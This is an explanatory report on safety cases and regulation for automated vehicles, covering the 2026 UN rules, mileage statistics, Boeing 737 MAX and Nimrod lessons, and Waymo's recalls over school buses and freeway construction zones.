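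International guidance for Level 3 and Level 4 systems covers design, testing and safety after deployment. However, according to BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems*, the guidance exempts systems that were already operating or in development when it was published, including many of today's fleets.

The United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulation on fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. Its requirements appear in two legal texts because countries belong to different agreements. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, and they will accept each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada were among 13 countries that voted for the other text, which does not include this mutual recognition. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects the rules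 to enter into force in January 2027.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave a date about one month after adoption. That seems too early under the 1958 agreement, which gives governments six months to object.

The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, show that its test methods are credible, record safety data in the vehicle and report on its performance in service. At a session in March, Japan's representative explained that the drafts relied more on these measures and the safety case than on strict pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The benchmark is a "competent and careful human driver" (Gardner, *UN automated driving regulation*, 2026). The regulation does not express this benchmark as a crash rate. The draft's performance requirements are qualitative, for example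 that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

Much will therefore depend on how strictly each authority questions the evidence. Their strictness matters less directly in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules, though companies may still use it as a benchmark. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) describes the states as the main overseers of automated vehicles in operation, in the absence of a unified federal framework.

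The rules are still developing. A follow-up working group is due to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, with safety-case provisions on the agenda, according to GlobalAutoRegs. China has also published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs says it will apply to new types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028.

### How many miles would prove a car safe

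Regulators ask for arguments as well as tests partly because no affordable amount of driving can settle the question of rare, fatal crashes. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / n

After a fleet drives a million miles without a death, its true death rate could still be as high as 3 per million miles. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles in 2023. To lower the upper bound to the human rate, a fleet would have to drive about 238 million miles (3 / 0.0000000126) without a death, and more if any deaths occurred.

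| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.26 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 238 million |
| 1 | 376 million |
| 2 | 500 million |

A system whose true death rate was half the human rate would still have only a 22% chance of meeting the first target of 238 million miles without a death.

Large fleets can now cover such distances. California's figures for remote assistance stops imply that Waymo drove about 33 million miles there between July and September 2026. At that pace, it would pass 238 million in about 22 months, but the software will have changed several times by then. If a company replaced its driving software every quarter, each version would have only about 33 million miles in the state. Even with no deaths, the upper bound on a version's death rate would be 9 per 100 million miles, seven times the human rate.

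Miles driven before a change keep some value if the company can show, with new evidence, that the change did not affect the relevant behaviour. The UK's flight-planning software lost an important check when the manufacturer rewrote it in 2021, so the old version's good record was a poor guide to the new one. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* argues more generally that software updates change behaviour in ways periodic certification cannot track.

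Companies can learn more quickly from injuries and airbag deployments, which are much more common than deaths. But a system could avoid most minor collisions and still have a rare, deadly weakness. The average for human drivers is also a rough comparison because it includes drunk drivers, old cars and roads that robotaxis never use.

The same formula shows why railways and aircraft manufacturers rely so heavily on analysis. Proving a limit of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years for a single aircraft flying nonstop.

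### When a person counts as a safeguard

Analysts often add a person to a fault tree as one more barrier. If they assume that a worker beside the van would press its stop button nine times out of ten, the calculated rate at which the van keeps driving when it should stop falls from 8 in 10 million hours to 8 in 100 million. That moves it from the band for safety integrity level (SIL) 2 to the band for SIL 3, so one optimistic assumption about a person can raise the claimed level by one.

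Process engineers are usually more cautious than this example. They commonly assume that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm at least once in ten times, and they count the response only if the operator has many minutes. For automated transport, a person should count only under these conditions:

- The alert does not depend on the part that failed.
- The person has more time than people needed in realistic tests.
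- The controls still work after the failure.
- Enough people are on duty when many vehicles fail together.
- The tests used ordinary staff who did not expect the failure.

The remote driver fails the third condition when the van loses its link, because a command to stop would have to travel over that link. When the picture freezes, the driver can meet the conditions only if the screen shows how old the image is. Waymo's agents would have failed the fourth condition during the San Francisco blackout, and the Cambrian signallers' check failed the first.

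The maritime code's approval process at least makes these assumptions visible. The applicant must describe who does what in normal operation, after faults and in emergencies, in enough detail for the authority to judge the operators' workload. Remote operators should also take part in realistic trials before the ship receives its certificates. Neither provision sets a minimum success rate for operators, so an authority could still accept an optimistic estimate of how often they will succeed.

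### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after their manufacturer relied on pilots to contain a software failure. A Lion Air flight crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

Both had a program called MCAS, which moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. It took the angle between the wing and the oncoming air from only one of the aircraft's two sensors. A false reading could therefore activate it in normal flight. The safety assessment allowed this through a chain of assumptions:

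1. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement as a familiar fault and correct it quickly. US guidance allowed about four seconds.
2. With that response, the failure counted as major in normal flight, not catastrophic.
3. The limit was therefore one in 100,000 flight hours, and the rule against a single catastrophic failure did not apply. One sensor seemed sufficient.

The assumed response thus made the limit 10,000 times less strict. A 2019 US National Transportation Safety Board report on these assumptions found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tail without also simulating a false sensor reading. In a real failure, the false reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots had to work out which problem mattered while MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

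The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on the previous night's flight. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and landed safely. On the next flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times before the crew lost control. The Ethiopian pilots had heard of MCAS by then and switched off the motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel that moved the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

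A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. In safety-case terms, the simulator test was a rebuttal of the first assumption, and Boeing needed to answer it or change the design.

The sensor and the pilots were not independent safeguards either, because the same false reading activated MCAS and made the situation harder for the pilots to understand. Indonesian investigators also found faults in Lion Air's maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency, but a safeguard has to work with ordinary maintenance and crews.

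Boeing's redesign compares the two sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree. It also limits MCAS to one activation per event and keeps its force low enough for the pilots to overcome by pulling on the column. Making the aircraft depend less on a fast, correct diagnosis is more reliable than asking pilots to react sooner.

### The Nimrod review and the dispute over safety cases

A written safety case does not prevent this kind of error. A Royal Air Force Nimrod received one in 2005, and on 2 September 2006 the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

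The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, yet "missed the key dangers". The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise.

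In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the result "paper safety" and listed its faults as excessive length, obscure language, little input from operators, and audits that checked only the process. The review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", which would at least direct the writer's attention to what could go wrong.

Leveson argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that someone who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest, which is known as confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) summarises this objection to safety cases and adds that companies often write the case after they have finished the design, when changes are expensive. It concludes that a good case must also examine why the system may be unsafe.

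Wilkinson, who helped develop Britain's safety case rules for offshore oil platforms, replies that a strong regulator is the remedy for confirmation bias, and that Leveson pays too little attention to the regulator's role. Wilkinson points out that following detailed rules does not prove a system safe either. Leveson contrasts safety cases with the strict rules for US nuclear submarines, but Wilkinson thinks those rules suit one organisation with a few similar vessels better than an industry with many different designs. Britain's offshore regime combines detailed rules with safety cases.

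Leveson also stated that offshore oil and some other industries with safety cases had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson found no source for this and says that published North Sea data do not support it. Wilkinson's best evidence in response is a 2003 literature review, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules improved the identification and control of hazards. It also found mixed opinions about safety culture and disagreement over whether the benefits justified the cost.

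Other defenders question whether confirmation bias is a special weakness of safety cases. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) asked why the engineers who check civil aircraft designs did not suffer badly from it. The 737 MAX has since suggested that they can, although US certification did not use a safety case in the British sense. In another post, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Ladkin (2014) cited a study in which the bias played no role in people's ability to spot logical fallacies. This only partly answers the concern, because the Nimrod safety case failed mainly by missing dangers, and a logically sound document can still omit a danger such as a hot pipe.

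Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, give the most balanced assessment. They reject the premise that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They also concede that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, since it consists largely of interviews and accounts of individual projects. Accidents are too rare, and projects too different, for a simple comparison. Most other safety methods have the same problem, so Habli and colleagues ask whether a safety case works better than the alternatives in a given setting.

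A safety case is most useful when it can lead to a system being rejected. In Auckland, reviewers concluded that the port could not make a robust case for its automated carriers, so managers learned of the problem before anyone was hurt. One practical safeguard is to pay a separate team to look for flaws in the case, and to publish its objections with the answers. The team should have access to the people who operate the system, who are likely to know about faults that the designers do not.

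### Safety cases for learned software

There is even less evidence for software that learns from examples. Engineers have shown that they can write a safety case for such software, but nobody appears to have shown that doing so reduces accidents. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) offers reusable arguments for models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into driving actions. The arguments cover two goals, refusing dangerous instructions and carrying out safe ones. The method breaks each goal down by hazard or situation until engineers can attach evidence to each part.

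Reusable arguments save work and can remind engineers of hazards they might forget. They can also make a weak case look complete, because the structure is sound even when the evidence is not. Habli and colleagues found very few reports of companies reusing arguments this way, so there is little experience to judge them by.

The hardest step is showing that test results will hold on the road. A company might claim that its software detects pedestrians and support this with a million test images. In the car park experiment in Germany, a person lying on the ground was outside the model's training data, and more images of people standing up would not have shown whether the model could detect someone lying down. Engineers can limit the claim to certain conditions, but they can't list every posture, costume and shadow that a camera may encounter.

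Monitoring in service can supply some of the missing evidence. Schubert and colleagues give the example of detecting pedestrians on a crossing. The most useful indicator would be how often the software misses someone, but a car cannot measure this directly because its software does not register the people it misses. Engineers can instead monitor indirect signs, such as disagreement between several models, or conditions that make errors more likely, such as darkness and bad weather.

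Comparing models cannot reveal a mistake that all of them make, just as voting between identical computers cannot reveal a fault they share. Schubert and colleagues know of no public account of how companies such as Waymo and Zoox choose their indicators, so outsiders cannot tell which failures the indicators would reveal. A regulator could ask each company to state in advance what indicator reading would make it withdraw a claim and take its cars off the road.

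## What incident investigations show, and whether fixes hold

Incidents in service show whether the assumptions in a safety case were right. The lessons depend on who investigates, what data the vehicle stored and whether anyone checks that the repair worked. Waymo has had to return to two kinds of error after issuing a fix, so its cars are a useful test of whether fixes hold.

### Who investigates, and with what powers

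Independent boards, such as the NTSB in the United States and RAIB in the UK, look for causes and recommend changes, but they cannot order a company to adopt the changes. The NTSB has made the school district and Waymo formal parties to its Austin school bus investigation. This gives investigators help from people who know the system, although Waymo built it.

Regulators can force companies to act. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, can demand documents and order recalls, though manufacturers usually start recalls themselves. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, warns that an incomplete answer can bring fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million. State regulators control permits, which lets California's DMV keep a fleet off a type of road while the company is still looking for the cause of a problem.

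The company holds most of the evidence. The letter asked Waymo for:

- the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus
- the time of each request for remote assistance, and video of the agent's part in it
- whether any system was in a degraded state
- a reconstruction showing the car's planned path beside the paths it predicted for other road users.

School buses often have cameras of their own, but those show only what the car did.

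### What a vehicle or ship has to record

California law requires an automated car to keep its sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. A car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not trigger that rule. NHTSA had to ask separately for video of such incidents, from 30 seconds before to 30 seconds after each possible violation.

Germany's Road Traffic Act covers more, requiring the vehicle's keeper to store data when the technical supervisor intervenes, an accident or near miss occurs, the vehicle swerves or changes lane unexpectedly, or something malfunctions. The data include commands sent from outside the vehicle and the network delay. Under this rule, the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin would probably have been recorded automatically.

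The drafters of the maritime code disagreed about how detailed its provisions on stored data should be. One draft listed the times at which a ship entered a degraded state or carried out a fallback response among the data to be stored on board and at the remote operations centre. In *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and IACS, an association of ship classification societies, proposed deleting that line because they thought general provisions on data logging already covered it. A general clause is tidier but gives shipowners more room to decide which data to record. The copy ashore also matters because the one on board may be lost if the ship sinks.

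None of these rules clearly requires a company to save the exact image the operator saw. Without it, investigators cannot tell whether the operator answered carelessly or responded reasonably to a bad image.

### Two ways to analyse one incident

Investigators can have good data and still draw a narrow lesson from it. In a hypothetical example, a driverless tractor in a port stops at night in front of three cones, in a lane that a repair crew has closed. The tractor's software prompts the control room operator to confirm whether the lane is open. The operator answers yes, and the tractor drives on and hits the crew's empty van.

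A chain of events puts this in order:

1. The crew sets out cones but does not report the closure.
2. The tractor stops and sends its question.
3. The operator, whose map shows no closure, answers yes.
4. The tractor hits the van.

The analyst then looks for a link to remove. The operator's answer is the obvious link, so the port retrains the operator. The method is quick, and anyone can check the sequence against the logs. Its weakness is that the analyst chooses where the chain begins.

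Leveson's Causal Analysis based on System Theory applies STPA's ideas about control to accidents that have already happened. The analyst asks what each person or system was supposed to control and why the wrong action seemed right at the time.

| Who or what had control | Wrong action | Why it seemed right | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair crew | Did not report the closure | The form takes longer than the repair. | Let crews close a lane with one call |
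| Operator | Answered yes | The map was clear and the image too dark to show the van. | Add "cannot tell" as an answer |
| Tractor software | Accepted the answer | It had no rule for an answer that contradicts cones. | Treat cones as a closure until someone on site clears them |
| Port managers | Allowed unreported closures | Nobody counted them. | Compare repair records with reported closures |

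This approach produces better remedies, because three of the four changes would help even if the next operator were just as careless. It also takes longer, needs honest interviews and does not rank its findings, so a port could end up with forty recommendations and no idea which to carry out first. It makes sense to establish the chain of events first and then ask the wider questions about each event. The NTSB's preliminary account of Austin is still mostly a chain of events.

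### School buses: the 2025 recall and after

Waymo first attributed its school bus problem to an interaction between two features. Its cars have long had a function that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's own account, a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and start driving to clear the road.

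Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept going. The same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped bus, close to children who were getting off. A media report of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an inquiry on 17 October. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged it likely that similar incidents had happened earlier, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

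Waymo sent out corrected software between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 citations, the last from 14 November, and no collisions.

At least five of the Austin incidents came after the update, according to a news story reposted as techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*. The story also reports that Waymo refused the school district's request to stop driving around schools at the start and end of the day. By early January the district knew of 20 incidents, according to Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026). Two more followed on 12 and 14 January, the second involving a bus on a special-needs route.

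On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the company's fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete.

Most of the Waymo school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but this does not by itself show that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while the period after it is much longer and the fleet has grown. For example, if there had been 10 incidents in the two months before the fix and 12 in the ten school months after it, with twice as many cars, most incidents would have come after the fix even though the rate per car had fallen by 88%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted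 Came After the Software Fix* (2026) also reports Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March.

The update most likely removed one cause and left others. In the 12 January incident, the car did stay put at first, and moved only after the remote agent gave a wrong answer. No change to the rule about blocking buses could have prevented that.

### Construction zones and police directions

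The record on freeways is worse. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the events up to June. The table's autumn events come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricts freeway driving for a time. |
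| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricts freeway driving again. |
| 12 June | Waymo reports a recall of 3,871 vehicles. |
| 16–29 June | The fleet receives new software, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June. |
| 1 October–6 November | Waymo cars are involved in eight more closed-lane incidents. |
| 9 November | Three cars enter a construction closure, apparently the one on Highway 101 near Burlingame. |
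| 11 November | California's DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. |
| 17 November | The ban becomes public. Waymo says it has also paused freeway driving in its other markets. |
| 19 November | Waymo files two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. |

The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, prioritise them over other freeway hazards and slow the car if it might be inside one. It did not solve the problem. There were 13 reported entries in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet was larger by then, so the rate per car may have fallen. The later count does not show whether the software worked for a few months or whether cars kept entering closed lanes all summer.

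A smaller update failed sooner. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo changed its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. The three entries followed on 9 November.

California also cited an incident on Highway 280, in which a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that crews can clear debris ahead. There is no sign or marking for this, and most drivers work out that they should stay behind from the patrol car's movements.

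The ban covers Waymo's driverless permits for both commercial service and testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo can still test on freeways with a trained person in the car. Before driverless trips resume there, it has to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes. The wider pause affects all five areas where Waymo had offered freeway service: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

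One of the November recalls concerns these closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of the month. The other concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November, too recently for anyone to know whether it works.

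Keeping the cars off freeways is so far the only measure certain to keep them out of closed freeway lanes, but it moves the same trips onto city streets, which have more pedestrians.

The recall system is poorly suited to judging such repairs. In a letter headed *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), NHTSA reminds Waymo that it must send eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, which mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. That is useful for airbags, because owners may take years to have them replaced. Waymo updated every car in two weeks, but a completion rate of 100% does not show whether the software works. A more useful report would state how many closures the cars encountered and how many they entered. Even then, a fleet that passed 1,000 closures without an error could have a true error rate of about 3 in 1,000,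 by the 3/n bound.

### The crash record

By contrast, Waymo's overall crash figures look very good. Rivers cites the company's September 2026 claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The fleet had probably driven well over 200 million miles by then, since NHTSA reported that it had passed 100 million by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week.

In an earlier, smaller study, Waymo's own researchers compared crashes per mile with nobody at the wheel to police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*). They counted crashes regardless of fault and adjusted the human rates for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes per mile between vehicles at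 intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent than for human drivers.

Insurance claims support the same conclusion. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared liability claims from 25.3 million miles of Waymo driving with those for human-driven cars. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. The gap was nearly as large against recent car models, so the lack of modern safety equipment in older cars explains little of it.

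Several limits matter here:

- Waymo employees took part in both studies, although the first went through peer review.
- Police never hear about many minor crashes, so the human figure depends on an estimate of how many are missing.
- Deaths are too rare to support a firm comparison at these mileages.
- The 56.7 million miles ended in January 2025 and covered ordinary streets. They include neither the release that caused the school bus problem nor the public freeway service, which began that November.

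The last limit matters most for the recalls, because the study doesn't cover errors that happened later or on other kinds of road. The safety advantage on city streets is still too large for these objections to explain, at least for crashes that injure someone.

Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that beating the average human driver is not enough if an autonomous vehicle shifts risk onto vulnerable people, drives negligently or shows a pattern of defects that would justify a recall.

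An example with invented numbers shows how both sides can be right. Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes in 100 million miles and a robotaxi fleet has 2 over the same distance, or 90% fewer. In those miles, the fleet meets 1,000 closed lanes and enters 100 of them, and one of those entries causes one of its two crashes. The 90% figure already includes that crash. But if human drivers enter only one closed lane in 1,000, a robotaxi passing a road worker is 100 times as likely as a human driver to enter the work area.

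The failures repeat because the cars share software, which is also why the UK's two flight-planning systems failed on the same flight plan. Shared software probably explains why seven cars entered closed lanes on a single day in May. An average per mile does not show such clusters. A good repair also reaches every car within days, faster than human drivers could be retrained, so the quality of each repair matters a great deal.

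### What outsiders can learn

Federal reporting rules focus on crashes. A standing order from 2021 requires companies to report serious ones within days. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck and slightly injured a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January.

That order doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus or drives through a work zone without hitting anyone. Such cases become known through bystanders' videos, police citations, bus cameras and the company's own monitoring. Relying on these sources also distorts comparisons between cities. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools 6, but the difference may be due more to the number of cameras or Waymo cars in each city than to how the cars behaved.

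The public may not see figures that the regulator has, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of their answers confidential and supply a second version with those parts blacked out. According to Bot Mutiny, the total number of school bus incidents is blacked out in the November filing, so readers know that most came after the fix but not how many there were. Regulators also need the original video and logs, because they cannot rely on a company's summary. Cruise, for example, left the dragging out of its first reports.

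Companies could settle much of the argument by publishing, for each recalled behaviour, how often their cars encountered the situation, how often they handled it wrongly, and how both figures changed after the update. NHTSA has already asked Waymo for the first figure for school buses. Releasing that figure would reveal little about how the software works, so the case for keeping it secret is weak.
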